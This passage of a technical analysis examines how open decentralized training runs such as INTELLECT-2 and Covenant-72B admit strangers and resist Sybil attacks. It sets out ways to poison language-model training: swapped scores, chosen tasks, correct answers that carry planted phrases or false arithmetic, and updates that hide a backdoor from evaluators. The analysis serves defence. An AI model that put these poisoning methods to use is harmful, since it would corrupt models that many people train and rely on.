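| By a fixed initial stake | 47.6% |

The paper describes 300 Sybils as 30 percent of the network, but alongside 1,000 honest nodes they make up 23 percent. If each Sybil had a reputation of 0.5 and each honest node 0.85, the Sybils would hold only 15 percent of the votes. The puzzle was a weak baseline because it took five seconds to solve, so an attacker could create all 300 identities with 25 minutes of computing. The test also gave honest nodes time to build their reputations before the attack. They would not have this advantage against an attack at the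 start of a run, when everyone has a reputation of 0.5.

### The patient attacker

An attacker can also behave well until it has earned trust. Gorbunov and colleagues tested a version of this with 16 machines training an image classifier. Seven of them worked honestly for 1,000 steps, then attacked at every step until the others banned them, usually in less than 150 steps. The model recovered from every type of attack when two machines served as validators at each step, which used an eighth of the computing power. Starting the attacks at step 10,000 instead made no significant difference. In a larger test, 31 of 64 machines attacked the training of a small language model, and the others banned all 31 within 100 to 150 steps.

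These attackers gained little by waiting because the run checked trusted participants as often as before. The tests did not cover probation, because all the participants were there from the start. Nobody had to earn trust, and nobody came back under a new key after a ban. The image experiments also measured accuracy for at least 2,000 steps after the last ban, which gave the model time to recover. An attacker that waits for the final steps would leave no such time, and the organiser would have to notice the damage and go back to an earlier checkpoint.

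*OpenCLAW-Nexus* includes no such test and lists "reputation farming" among its limitations as a problem that still needs analysis. Under its formula, a new key that does bad work from the beginning falls below 0.3, the minimum for voting, after two failures. A key with a long perfect record needs 24 failures in a row to fall that far, and 14 to fall below a newcomer's score of 0.5. An attacker can then drop the key and register another.

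Even this assumes that the evaluators recognise bad work. They measure accuracy on ordinary examples, so an update that plants a hidden behaviour without lowering accuracy could improve the attacker's reputation. The experiments included an attack of this kind, but the reported figure is the model's accuracy on clean images, which doesn't show whether the model learned the hidden behaviour.

A contributor's track record is useful mainly against attackers who are impatient or whose misconduct is easy to recognise. Guarding against the rest requires limits on what even the most trusted contributor can do in a single round.

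### Records in live runs

Covenant-72B is the clearest example of a live run with a lasting record of its contributors, since Gauntlet keeps an OpenSkill skill rating for each one. INTELLECT-1 took a plain average, so a node that had joined that morning counted as much as one present from the start. Psyche chooses its witnesses at random rather than by their record. In both cases, the organiser decided who could join instead of relying on reputation within the run. Pluralis has a leaderboard that totals each account's work, but it would count as reputation only if the run used it to decide how to treat later work.

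Bittensor protects newly registered keys from removal for an initial period, an advantage that older keys lack. An owner whose key is about to lose its place can therefore get a new period of protection by registering a new key. This costs the owner the registration fee, plus any deposit left frozen under the old key.

None of these runs appears to have used a fixed probation like the one Gorbunov and colleagues proposed. INTELLECT-1 and Psyche could hardly have done so, because they lacked exact checks that took little compute.

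## Open entry for work that can be checked: INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect could check rollouts with little compute, but it had no similarly efficient way to check pseudo-gradients. When it trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, in 2025, it therefore opened only rollout generation to strangers' machines, since it could inspect the rollouts before using them. It kept the jobs that changed the weights on machines it trusted.

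### Dividing the work by trust

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues) describes three kinds of machine. Rollout workers download the current model, use it to answer mathematics and programming tasks, and score the answers. Validators check the results, and training nodes use the accepted answers to update the weights. Outsiders could run only the rollout workers, but those workers did about four fifths of the run's computation.

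If a validator rejects a worker's answers in INTELLECT-2, the run loses a few minutes of that worker's computing time, whereas a bad update in INTELLECT-1 was averaged directly with the others.

Each training step needed 4,096 answers, 16 for each of 256 tasks, and began once enough valid ones had arrived. A contributor's influence therefore depended on how many valid answers it delivered, which is roughly the proportional rule ($c = 1$). Extra keys could still help a contributor return after an expulsion or choose its tasks.

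### From hardware check to eviction

A new worker goes through these steps:

1. The contributor installs the worker software, which inspects the graphics cards, memory, storage and internet connection and reports anything unsuitable.
2. The software sends the machine's details and IP address to a discovery service and registers the machine on the ledger, a shared record on a blockchain.
3. A validator examines the machine and marks it as verified on the ledger.
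4. The orchestrator, Prime Intellect's coordinator software, sends the machine an invitation with a cryptographic signature that covers the machine's address and the run it may join. Once the ledger has confirmed the signature, the machine is an active contributor.
5. The worker sends regular signals, called heartbeats, and the orchestrator replies with work. A machine that misses too many heartbeats loses its place but can register again.
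6. The worker uploads its answers with proofs of the computation and records the submission on the ledger, which alerts the validators.
7. The validators accept or reject the file. The training nodes read only accepted files, and a rejection leads to slashing and eviction.

Jaghouar and colleagues say the invitation is meant to protect against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with requests. A worker doesn't need to know the orchestrator's address until the orchestrator contacts it. The organiser can also refuse anyone by not sending an invitation, though Jaghouar and colleagues don't mention this as a purpose.

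### A stake that the organiser supplied

Workers did have to post a stake. The sample log in Prime Intellect's *Deploy Worker on Your Own GPUs* shows an INTELLECT-2 worker depositing 200 tokens, leaving it with a balance of zero. But Prime Intellect had sent the contributor those tokens during sign-up, and the guide says contributors can "safely approve the staking".

The run used a test network, and Prime Intellect's *Contribution Guidelines* describe contributed computing as "purely a donation and for testing purposes only". The tokens therefore probably had no cash value, although some contributors may have hoped they would gain one. A worthless stake can't satisfy the deterrence condition if cheating brings any gain. Because the work was donated, however, a free-rider had little to gain except a better place on the leaderboard, while a saboteur risked losing only its access to the run.

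Workers also needed approval to register. In the sample log, the first five attempts fail with the message that the provider "is not whitelisted yet", and the sixth succeeds after about 50 seconds. The short wait suggests that approval was automatic, but the guide doesn't give the criteria.

Prime Intellect's launch post, *INTELLECT-2*, invited anyone to contribute "permissionlessly". The word is accurate if Prime Intellect whitelisted everyone who met the published conditions, and there is no sign that it turned such people away. But the run was open only because Prime Intellect chose to keep it open, since it could have refused someone by withholding the tokens, the whitelisting or the invitation.

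The tokens may have worked better as a limit on how many stakes an attacker could post than as a deposit the attacker could lose. If Prime Intellect sent them only once per account, an attacker needed another account for each additional stake. But the ledger distinguishes the provider, who posts the stake, from the compute nodes the provider adds. If one stake covered several nodes, a single account could have had many node addresses.

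People without suitable hardware could rent it from the organiser. Under the managed option in Prime Intellect's *Rent & Contribute Compute*, the platform selected the graphics cards and the software, and the new machine joined after 10 to 15 minutes. Although the stake imposed no real cost, an attacker who used this option had to pay rent for each machine.

It is hard to tell how many separate parties took part. Epoch AI counted more than 800 nodes, but the technical report's acknowledgements list only 18 contributors, two of which appear to be accounts belonging to the report's own authors. Even if the list leaves out many people, some parties probably ran many nodes.

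### What the validators check

As a worker writes an answer, it records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal numbers every 32 tokens, which slows generation by about 1 percent. A validator then runs the finished text through the correct model and compares that model's internal numbers with the fingerprint. This can be up to 100 times faster than writing the text, because the validator can process all the tokens at once instead of one after another. The method, TOPLOC, tolerates the small rounding differences between graphics cards but detects a different model or reduced numerical precision. Other checks look for answers that end too early, which would save the worker computation, and for word choices that suggest a smaller model wrote the text. The validators also confirm that the worker did its assigned tasks, that its reported scores are within the permitted range, and that the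 training software can read the file.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method accepted no altered computations and rejected no honest ones in tests. Its fingerprints take up 258 bytes per 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the space needed to store the numbers directly. Several of these researchers also built INTELLECT-2, so an independent test would be more convincing. But the method does address the problem that left Psyche's verification unfinished, because it compares a single pass through a fixed model, where rounding differences have much less time to accumulate than in training.

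Validators in INTELLECT-2 checked random subsets of the submitted data and typically finished within a minute. A cheating worker could therefore get some bad answers into training before a check caught it. If it could return immediately under a new key, it would be able to submit another series of unchecked answers, so even when work can be checked, the checks work better if new keys are hard to get.

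The scores are a more serious gap. Workers computed them, and Jaghouar and colleagues describe a check on their range but none that recalculates them. INTELLECT-2 used a training method called GRPO, which compares each answer's score $r_i$ with the other scores for the same task:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the average score and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. Suppose that a worker honestly writes 16 answers, of which four are correct. With a score of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the correct answers get an $A_i$ of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If the worker swaps the scores, the wrong answers get 0.58 and the correct ones −1.73. All these numbers look plausible, so a range check would pass them, but training would now push the model towards wrong answers.

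A validator could close this gap for mathematics with very little computation by comparing the final answers with the known ones. Programming tasks are harder because the validator would have to run code submitted by a stranger to score it. In INTELLECT-2, the workers ran the programs in restricted environments on their own machines.

### Addresses and tasks

A worker that could choose its own tasks might pick easy ones or submit work it had already done. Prime Intellect prevented this by drawing each worker's tasks with a random number generator that starts from the following seed:

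$$\text{seed} = \text{node address} \times \text{step} + \text{submissions so far in this step}.$$

The same seed always produces the same tasks, so a validator can repeat the draw and check whether the worker did the tasks it was assigned. A worker also cannot skip an unwanted task and take the next one, because the seed changes only after a submission.

This works only if contributors can't choose their addresses freely. An address comes from a cryptographic key, and an ordinary computer can quickly generate thousands of keys. Prime Intellect published the 285,000 tasks and the software, so an attacker could work out in advance which tasks an address would get. Suppose each submission contained one task, and the attacker wanted one from the rarest 0.1%. Finding an address that gets such a task at a particular step would take about 1,000 tries, and finding one that does so at two particular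 steps would take about a million. A well-chosen address therefore soon loses its advantage, and the attacker has to register another.

Alternatively, the attacker could register several keys and use its graphics card to answer for whichever key has the best tasks. If a tenth of all tasks suit its purpose, one key gets a suitable first task in 10 percent of steps. With 20 keys, at least one does in 88 percent of steps. The attacker delivers no more answers than it would with one key, but it can choose what they are about.

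The seed thus prevents a contributor with one address from choosing its tasks, but it relies on admission to keep that contributor to one address. Prime Intellect could prevent advance planning by adding a random number that it publishes only after registration for a step closes. An attacker that already held 20 keys could still pick the best one once the number appeared. To stop that, the run would have to limit the number of keys or penalise keys that work only occasionally, but the penalty would also affect people who lend their machines for a few hours.

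### What had changed since INTELLECT-1

The same organiser had relied on approval only months earlier. Several technical differences made it possible to loosen the rule:

| | INTELLECT-1 | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| What contributors' machines sent | Pseudo-gradients | Rollouts |
| Who updated the weights | All nodes together | Trusted training nodes |
| Check before use | None that could detect a false update | Validators test samples of the work |
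| Hardware | Eight H100 chips | Four RTX 3090 consumer cards were enough |
| Effect of a new arrival | Training paused for 30 to 60 minutes | No pause |

In its launch post, Prime Intellect credits the verification method TOPLOC with allowing the company to "truly open up participation". TOPLOC can confirm that a known model processed a given text, but it can't confirm that 100 steps of training produced a given set of weights, so it would have been of little use for a run like INTELLECT-1. The company also had to find a kind of training in which most of the work is running a model.

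The lower hardware requirement also mattered. The INTELLECT-1 instructions in an older version of Prime Intellect's *Rent & Contribute Compute* called for eight H100s deployed through the company's platform, and listed the use of contributors' own machines as "coming soon". This supports the view that Prime Intellect controlled most of that run's nodes. INTELLECT-2 contributors could use their own machines, but the software didn't run on some cheap cloud services that rent out only part of a machine's system.

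Workers in INTELLECT-2 also did not need to communicate with one another, so none could alter another's work, whereas a node in INTELLECT-1's ring could. If a rollout worker disappears, others only have to replace its unfinished answers.

Much of the system remained centralized. The ledger made registrations and contributions public, but the orchestrator issued the invitations, and Prime Intellect hosted both the orchestrator and the discovery service. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that these two services could become single points of failure and require contributors to trust them. They planned to replace the services with a network in which machines find one another directly.

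The weights were also distributed centrally. After each step, the training nodes sent the new model to relay servers, and the workers downloaded it from there. Jaghouar and colleagues considered letting workers share the model directly but rejected the idea because workers would see one another's IP addresses and could use them to launch attacks. The relays accepted connections only from active workers, so the organiser could also cut off a misbehaving machine by blocking its address at the relays.

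For home users, downloading the model may have been a bigger obstacle than any admission rule. The model was 62 gigabytes, and sending it to all workers took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second. A machine in Prime Intellect's sample log had a download speed of 165 megabits per second and would need about 50 minutes. The training nodes finished a step in about 22 minutes, so such a machine would risk falling behind and having the run discard its answers as outdated.

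### Correct answers with unwanted content

The checks are meant to establish that the right model did the assigned work, but a model can still learn bad habits from answers that are formally correct. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) tested this in *Hail to the Thief* with small language models that trained on one another's answers to mathematics and programming tasks. In the main experiments, one of the four participants was malicious and supplied a quarter of the answers. Its answers reached the correct result but included something unwanted along the way.

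The attack works because GRPO gives an entire answer a single score. If the final result is correct, training reinforces everything that led up to it, including a planted phrase or a false statement. The attacker doesn't have to change the weights or the scoring rule.

Within about 40 rounds of training, nearly all of the answers from honest participants' models contained an irrelevant phrase that the attacker had planted. An attack on basic arithmetic succeeded in about 90 percent of cases, and an attempt to make the models use an attacker's software library in their programs succeeded in more than 50 percent. A fourth attack more than doubled the length of the answers, which would make the finished model more expensive to run. A penalty for drifting from the original model, which INTELLECT-2 also used, did not prevent these attacks. Withholding the correct answers from participants didn't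 help either, since the attacker could estimate them by solving each task several times and taking the most common result.

Blagoev and colleagues point out that the attack's effect depends on the attacker's share of the answers, regardless of the number of participants. If everyone contributes equally, two malicious nodes out of eight have the same effect as one out of four. Extra keys would therefore add nothing to this attack in a run that can hold each machine to an honest amount of work.

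The share an attacker needs depends on how the run distributes tasks. When all participants answered the same tasks, the attack failed at very low shares because honest answers to each task competed with the malicious ones. When each participant answered different tasks, the attack on arithmetic remained almost as effective at lower shares. INTELLECT-2 probably resembled the second arrangement, since its workers reported how each answer compared with the others for the same task, and they needed all the answers to calculate this. However, the attack on arithmetic also required the attacker to choose its tasks, which the address-based seed was designed to prevent. An attacker with many addresses would still have some choice.

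Blagoev and colleagues propose two defences. The first checks whether each token is among the 50 that the shared model rates most likely at that point. This stopped the planted phrase and the software library but not the false arithmetic, because a small model gives the wrong number a high enough probability to pass. In the second, a separate language model reads each answer and gives it a score of zero if it is incorrect or contains malicious content. This stopped the same two attacks. The arithmetic attack succeeded at first, but the models unlearned the false statement after about 50 rounds. Neither defence stopped the attack on length, because honest answers can also be long. A task-specific limit on length would contain it.

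The judge accepted only 1.5 percent of the answers with false arithmetic and 3.8 percent of those with the planted phrase, but it also rejected about a quarter of the good solutions taken from the dataset. A run can tolerate losing some good answers, but it couldn't reasonably slash contributors on this evidence, because an honest worker whose answers passed 75 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of getting through ten in a row. A larger judge accepted 96 percent of the good solutions but let through 37 percent of the answers with the planted phrase. The tests didn't include attackers who wrote their answers to deceive the judge.

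These experiments used models with at most three billion parameters, and every participant updated its own copy. They did not include an attack on INTELLECT-2, whose model was ten times as large and might have been less affected by a small share of bad answers. But trusted training nodes would not by themselves have prevented such an attack, since they were supposed to learn from whatever the validators accepted.

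### Honest computation and harmless content

A validator that can only tell whether the right model wrote the text will reject a worker that cheats by copying a good solution from a textbook, even though the solution may do the model no harm. It will accept a worker that runs the right model faithfully 80 times and submits only the longest correct answer, as the attacker did in the experiment on length, because the model wrote every token. That selection still teaches the model a bad habit.

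The original version of TOPLOC didn't fully establish whether the model had written the text. A worker could take text from elsewhere, run it through the correct model and submit the resulting fingerprint, which would match. The separate check on word choice was meant to catch this by looking for unlikely words, but a carefully written text may contain few of them. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) acknowledges that the first version could not detect arbitrary text submitted this way.

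The second version makes the random choices reproducible. A language model picks each token partly at random, so a validator that knows the random numbers can estimate which token the model should have picked. Blagoev and colleagues argue that an exact version of this check would exclude every altered answer. It would also prevent a worker from generating 80 answers and choosing among them, if the run dictates the random numbers. If those numbers depended on the node's address, as the tasks did, an attacker with many addresses would again have many answers to choose from.

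### SYNTHETIC-2 and INTELLECT-3

Before INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect let anyone contribute computing power to SYNTHETIC-1, a project that used an existing model to generate reasoning examples. In June 2025, after INTELLECT-2, it began a larger project of this kind, SYNTHETIC-2. The company promised "no waitlist, no permission required" and no limit on how much computing power a contributor could bring. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports that more than 1,250 graphics cards joined in three days and helped produce four million examples.

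The model in SYNTHETIC-2 was too large for most contributors' machines, so machines worked in groups, with each machine holding one part of the model and passing intermediate results along. The validators first checked the group's final output. If it was correct, they treated the whole group as honest. If not, they went through the parts in order, found the first machine that had made a mistake and took away its reward. Without this second step, honest members could have lost their rewards because of a single bad machine.

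Opening a project like this is less risky than opening a training run, because the contributors produced a dataset that the organiser could inspect or remove examples from before anyone trained a model on it. In INTELLECT-2, by contrast, the training nodes used accepted answers within minutes.

Prime Intellect announced that the SYNTHETIC-2 tasks would be the basis for its next distributed reinforcement learning run, and mentioned a future coding model called INTELLECT-3. But it trained INTELLECT-3, a 106-billion-parameter model released in November 2025, on a cluster of 512 H200 chips rather than on contributors' machines, so it did not need to admit strangers or check their computations.

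The company still wanted outsiders to contribute tasks and the code that scores the answers. This raises a different trust problem, because a flawed scoring rule can train the model badly even if every machine applies it correctly.

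## Open entry with scored contributions: Gauntlet and Covenant-72B

INTELLECT-2 could admit strangers because its validators could test whether the right model had written a text. Gauntlet, a scoring system for runs on Bittensor, applies to pseudo-gradients, for which no such test was practical. Its validators apply a contributor's update to a copy of the model and measure whether the model gets better at predicting text, without checking how the contributor produced the update. The argument is that a run that can measure this improvement doesn't need to know who sent the update.

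Lidin and colleagues see another advantage in this. Gauntlet pays contributors more if they use extra data or find better settings, whereas a system that verifies a prescribed computation has to reject them because their results differ from the expected ones. Gauntlet's designers wanted people to compete by improving their hardware and software.

### Measuring what an update does

A validator starts from the loss $L(\theta, D)$, the model's average error in predicting a sample of text $D$. It compares the loss before and after applying a contributor's update $\Delta$:

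$$\text{LossScore} = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta,\, D).$$

If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the score is 0.002. An update that makes the model worse gets a negative score. The factor $\beta$ sets how far the validator moves the weights in this test. It is smaller than the training learning rate $\alpha$ because one contributor's update is noisier than an average of many, and larger test steps produced more negative scores and inconsistent rankings.

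The same contributor can use the same method in two successive rounds and get very different scores. But Lidin and colleagues found the rankings within a single round informative, since contributors who had processed more data tended to rank higher. Gauntlet therefore passes only the rankings to OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. OpenSkill treats each round as a match between a few randomly chosen contributors. From these matches it estimates every contributor's strength, called the LossRating, even though most contributors sit out most rounds.

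In a simulation with three contributors, the LossRating soon distinguished between one who processed 800,000 tokens per round, one who processed 400,000, and one whose model was three rounds out of date. The simulation covered differences in effort and technical faults, but not attempts to deceive the validator.

### Different data for each identity

Contributors upload their updates to their own cloud storage, where everyone can read them. This gives validators complete, time-stamped updates to score, which INTELLECT-1's ring never collected in one place. It also makes it easy to copy someone else's update before the deadline, or to register ten keys and upload one update ten times. Each copy lowers the loss as much as the original does, so validators can't detect either kind of copying from the LossScore.

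Gauntlet's answer is to assign each key its own portion of the training data in each round. The validator calculates one LossScore on the assigned portion and another on random data, and then updates a running average for that key:

$$\mu \leftarrow \gamma\mu + (1-\gamma)\,s,$$

where $s$ is +1 if the update helped more on the assigned data and −1 if it helped more on the random data. The constant $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly old results fade. A model usually improves most on text it has just trained on, so a contributor who used the assigned data should collect mostly +1s. If the assigned data win a share $q$ of the tests, $\mu$ settles near $2q - 1$, which is 0.6 when they win 80 percent. For a copied update, the "assigned" data are as unfamiliar as any other, so $q$ is about a half and $\mu$ stays close to zero.

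An owner of ten keys who trains one update on a single key's assigned data and uploads it under all ten would therefore get a good $\mu$ for that key and almost nothing for the other nine. But the owner could instead train one copy of the model on all ten portions and upload the result under every key, adding a little noise to disguise the duplication. Each key's update would then reflect its assigned data, though more weakly, because that data made up only a tenth of the training.

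How well that works depends on how clearly the test detects training on assigned data. Suppose that an honest key wins 99 percent of its tests, that its margin of victory follows a bell curve, and that the average margin is proportional to the share of training done on the key's assigned portion. Ten keys sharing one update would each win 59 percent of their tests and have a $\mu$ of about 0.18, compared with 0.98 for an honest key. Two keys sharing one update would each win 88 percent and have a $\mu$ of 0.76. Under these assumptions, the test stops an owner from using one update for many keys, but the owner could still run two keys with fairly high scores on one machine. In Covenant-72B, the portions assigned to different keys could overlap, which would make sharing an update even easier.

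### Quick checks on everyone else

To score an update, a validator has to run the model on two samples, before and after applying the update. It can do that for only a few contributors per round, so it uses checks that take less compute for a larger group. This group always includes the keys whose updates currently enter the model. A key fails these checks if its update is missing, has the wrong format, or arrives outside a short window at the end of the round.

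It also fails if its copy of the model is out of date. Each contributor sends two values from every block of weights, and the validator compares these $N$ values with its own:

$$\text{SyncScore} = \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\theta_i^{\text{validator}} - \theta_i^{\text{contributor}}\right|.$$

In the first run that used Gauntlet, every round moved each weight up or down by the learning rate $\alpha$. The average difference divided by $\alpha$ therefore roughly estimates how many rounds a copy has missed. Gauntlet allowed this score to be at most 3.

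Each failure multiplies $\mu$ by 0.75, so five in a row cut it to 24 percent of its former value. This quickly removes crashed and outdated machines but does little to stop a Sybil attacker, who can use one up-to-date copy of the model to supply the right values for any number of keys.

### Why the reward favours one strong key

A contributor's final score is $P = \mu \times \text{LossRating}$. Validators turn the scores into shares of the reward:

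$$x_p = \frac{(P_p - P_{\min})^c}{\sum_k (P_k - P_{\min})^c},$$

where $P_{\min}$ is the lowest score and Lidin and colleagues set $c = 2$. Their explanation is that someone with ten GPUs (graphics cards) should use them together to produce one excellent update instead of registering ten weak contributors.

By the splitting rule given earlier, dividing resources among ten keys multiplies the total squared score by $10^{1-2}$, or a tenth. If one GPU earns a score of 1 above the minimum and ten GPUs earn 10, a single key with all ten GPUs has a squared score of 100, while ten keys with one GPU each have a total of 10. The ten keys would also cost ten registration fees.

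This relies on the score rising in proportion to computing power, which the formula does not imply. The LossRating comes from rankings, which record who won but not by how much. Extra data also tend to bring diminishing improvements to an update. If the score is proportional to computing power raised to $s$, the reward is proportional to computing power raised to $2s$, and combining GPUs under one key earns more only when $s$ is above one half. For example, if ten GPUs together scored only twice as much as one, their single key would have a squared score of 4. Ten separate keys scoring 1 each would have a total of 10, so splitting would earn two and a half times as much.

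The calculation also depends on the lowest score. Suppose that ten GPUs do earn a score of 10, but somebody else's key has a score of −10, which can happen because $\mu$ can be negative. Measured from that minimum, the strong key has 20 and each weak key has 11. Squaring gives 400 for the single key and 10 × 121 = 1,210 for the ten weak keys, so splitting is now about three times as profitable. An owner could cause this deliberately by registering one extra key and making it perform badly on its assigned data. Measuring from a fixed zero point instead of the lowest score would prevent this.

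### Why influence favours many keys

The scores also determine whose updates enter the model, but by a different rule. The $G$ highest-scoring contributors each get a weight of $1/G$, and everyone else gets zero. Lidin and colleagues chose this rule partly for simplicity. They also wanted to encourage a small number of strong contributors while keeping others in reserve to replace any of the top $G$ who become unreliable.

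Scoring far above the cut-off brings more money but no more influence. Someone who wants influence would therefore put just enough computing power behind each key to stay above the cut-off and use the rest to run more keys. The table shows the options for an owner of ten GPUs when $G = 15$, again assuming that scores are proportional to computing power and that the lowest score is zero.

| | One key with ten GPUs | Five keys with two each | Ten keys with one each |
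|---|---|---|---|
| Total of squared scores, which sets the reward | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Share of the update if one GPU is enough for a place | 7% | 33% | 67% |
| Share of the update if a place takes two GPUs | 7% | 33% | 0% |

Rewards push a contributor who wants money towards the first column. A saboteur would choose the second or third and accept the lost income as part of the cost of the attack. The saboteur can take Douceur's $\lfloor R/r \rfloor$ places, where $r$ is whatever the weakest selected contributor needs. Stronger competition among honest contributors raises $r$, which makes the run harder to capture.

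The organiser could use the reward shares as weights in the average, which would remove the advantage of splitting if the two assumptions hold. But squared weights would give the largest contributor most of the influence over the model, as squaring did in the earlier example with sixteen cards.

### The 1.2-billion-parameter run

Lidin and colleagues first used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters, in what they believed was the first truly permissionless pre-training run. The run lasted 20,000 rounds and averaged the updates of the top 15 contributors in each. Participants received a training script that they could change freely. It aimed for about 400,000 tokens per round, but a single H100 could process more than that in a round.

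The finished model scored about the same as one trained conventionally on 120 billion tokens. Both got 51.0 percent on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, and they were within half a point of each other on two other tests. The comparison isn't exact because nobody could measure how much data the contributors used, though the estimate is 100 to 200 billion tokens. For the first half of the run, the loss fell faster than in the conventional training, which suggests that the rewards led contributors to process more data or improve their settings.

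The validators could score only five contributors per round, while fifteen updates entered the model. At least ten of the fifteen were therefore accepted based on the sender's record and the quick checks. This filter is much weaker than the one in the earlier example of ninety useless keys, where the validator tested every submission. If 25 keys submit updates and the validator tests five at random, a key selected for aggregation that suddenly turns hostile has an 80 percent chance of escaping the loss test in that round. If five selected keys turn hostile together, all of them escape 29 percent of the time. Usually the validator tests one or two of them, and the rest go through.

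The designers acknowledge the danger of oversized updates. Learn Bittensor, a guide to the network, reports that one Christmas Day somebody disrupted the whole subnet with pseudo-gradients containing very large numbers. The developers spent 48 hours repairing it and then strengthened the defences.

In the published version of Gauntlet, the software scales every update to the same length before averaging, so each of the fifteen selected keys counts equally. The LossScore can't catch oversized updates because, in the published algorithm, the validator reduces each update to its signs, plus or minus, before testing it. An update multiplied by a thousand therefore gets the same score as the original. The 1.2-billion-parameter run also reduced the averaged update to its signs. This limited the damage from any single round, but it meant that one key could decide the direction of weights on which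 the others were evenly divided.

Lidin and colleagues also admit that some malicious behaviour may escape the scoring. Because the LossScore is an average over ordinary text, it could reward an update that plants a hidden behaviour, as could the evaluators in *OpenCLAW-Nexus*. Under equal weights, an attacker could plant the behaviour faster by including it in the updates of several selected keys.

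### Covenant-72B

The team behind Gauntlet, by then called Covenant AI, later trained Covenant-72B, a model sixty times as large. The run began on 12 September 2025 and covered about 1.1 trillion tokens in roughly 6,190 rounds. Each round had 20 minutes of training, or 30 local steps, followed by about 70 seconds of communication. Without interruptions, that many rounds would take 91 days.

Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report, invited "anyone in the world" to take part without approval. To join, a contributor registered on the subnet, set up a cloud storage folder and published the folder's location and read key on the blockchain. In practice, contributors needed at least eight B200 chips, which are newer and more powerful than the H100s used in INTELLECT-1. Someone with a smaller machine could still join, but would struggle to process enough data in 20 minutes to be selected.

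When contributors found ways to train faster, the organiser shortened the time allowed, to save time and make its token estimates more reliable. This also leaves machines with less spare time, so it is harder to use one for a second key, though Covenant AI doesn't present that as a purpose. Owners of slower machines also find it harder to keep up.

Each contributor sent only 64 of every 4,096 numbers in its update, rounded to two bits each. This reduced traffic by a factor of more than 146, but it rules out a standard defence, which is to take the median of the updates separately for each weight. That median is zero unless at least half of the contributors send a number for the weight. Since each contributor sent one number in 64, the median would leave most of the model unchanged unless they largely chose the same weights. Covenant-72B instead used a plain average, after scaling the updates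 relative to their median length.

The run could average submissions from up to 20 contributors per round. As noted earlier, Lidin and colleagues report means of 24.4 active and 16.9 selected contributors per round in their appendix on participation. About three places were therefore empty in a typical round, even though seven or eight submissions were left out. They attribute the exclusions to failed checks and poor work, including suspected copying. So a newcomer who did honest work could probably have taken a vacant place without outperforming anyone. This would also have helped an attacker who planned to behave well at first, and who would have needed nine selected keys for a majority in a typical round.

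Lidin and colleagues set the rewards so that there would always be slightly more active contributors than places, with replacements ready when someone left, but there was less competition than the organiser had wanted. Low participation towards the middle of the run meant that reaching the planned number of tokens would take longer than expected, so they stopped lowering the learning rate for 13,500 steps.

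### How many owners were there?

Clark (2026), in the AI research newsletter *ImportAI 449*, describes the run as the work of about 20 distinct peers. That is the number of places in a round, whereas Lidin and colleagues count at least 70 unique contributors over the whole run. If they had all taken part equally, each would have been included in the average for 24 percent of the rounds, or about 22 days.

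Lidin and colleagues obtained the figure of 70 by counting UIDs on the blockchain. A UID is the number of a place on the subnet, and when one key loses its place, the next key to register can take over the number. They therefore call 70 a lower bound on the number of distinct participants. It is a lower bound on the number of keys, since each UID had at least one key behind it and may have had several in succession. It isn't necessarily a lower bound on the number of owners, because one owner can hold many keys at once, and an owner who loses a place and registers again may come back under a different number.

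The 70 UIDs could have belonged to 70 companies, to seven owners with ten machines each, or to a changing group of well over a hundred. Each subnet is also limited to 192 contributors and 64 validators, according to *Bittensor und TAO*, an article from the Swiss cryptocurrency outlet CVJ.CH, so the UID count could not exceed those limits even if thousands of people had taken turns.

The records give some evidence of which keys share an owner. The blockchain shows when each key registered, and the cloud folders show when each update arrived. Keys that appeared on the same day, stopped at the same moments and came back together may have had a common owner, or they may have belonged to separate customers of one data centre that had a power cut. Payments that lead to a common account would be better evidence, though a careful attacker would use separate accounts.

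The hardware requirement is more reassuring than the count. If the checks worked, each selected key needed roughly eight B200s of its own, so an owner with ten selected keys contributed as much computing power as ten separate participants. That owner would still have had ten times the influence of an owner with one.

### The finished model

Covenant-72B answered 67.1 percent of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Under the same conditions, LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens, got 65.6 percent, and K2, another conventionally trained model of similar size, got 65.5. On HellaSwag, Covenant-72B got 80.6 percent, behind LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3 and K2's 82.9. It beat two much smaller models, INTELLECT-1 and Psyche's Consilience, on all seven tests, though it led INTELLECT-1 by only 0.2 points on one.

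Lidin and colleagues caution that these comparisons are not fully controlled, because the models differ in their data, training recipes and how they divide text into tokens. The data made a clear difference to Covenant-72B, whose MMLU score rose from 62.5 to 67.1 in the last 90 rounds, when the organiser switched to higher-quality text that included instructions and mathematics. LLaMA-2 was also an old model by 2026, and Clark writes that people would have been pleased with a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024.

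The model's test scores are good evidence that nobody ruined the run, and that strangers' updates can produce a competent model. They can't show whether anyone tried to attack the run, or whether the model contains a planted behaviour that the tests don't trigger.

### The validator who names the contributors

Bittensor's validators share the decision on who gets paid, in proportion to their stake, but Gauntlet relies on a single validator for the model itself. "For the sake of simplicity", Lidin and colleagues write, the validator with the most stake publishes the list of the top $G$ contributors. It also supplies the checkpoints that newcomers and restarted machines load. Lidin and colleagues say future versions could decentralise both tasks.

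Contributors are formally free to ignore the list, since each machine downloads the updates and averages them itself. But a contributor that averages a different set of updates ends up with different weights. The quick check compares its model with the validator's, so its SyncScore rises and its own score falls. The check is meant for outdated machines, but it also makes everyone follow the lead validator's choice.

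A dishonest lead validator could name 20 keys of its own, or leave out a contributor it disliked, without changing anyone's score. Others could notice, because the scores and the list are public, but they would have to persuade people to move their stake to another validator. An attacker might also find it easier to become the validator with the most stake than to run half of the machines, in which case the limits on contributors' identities would offer no protection.

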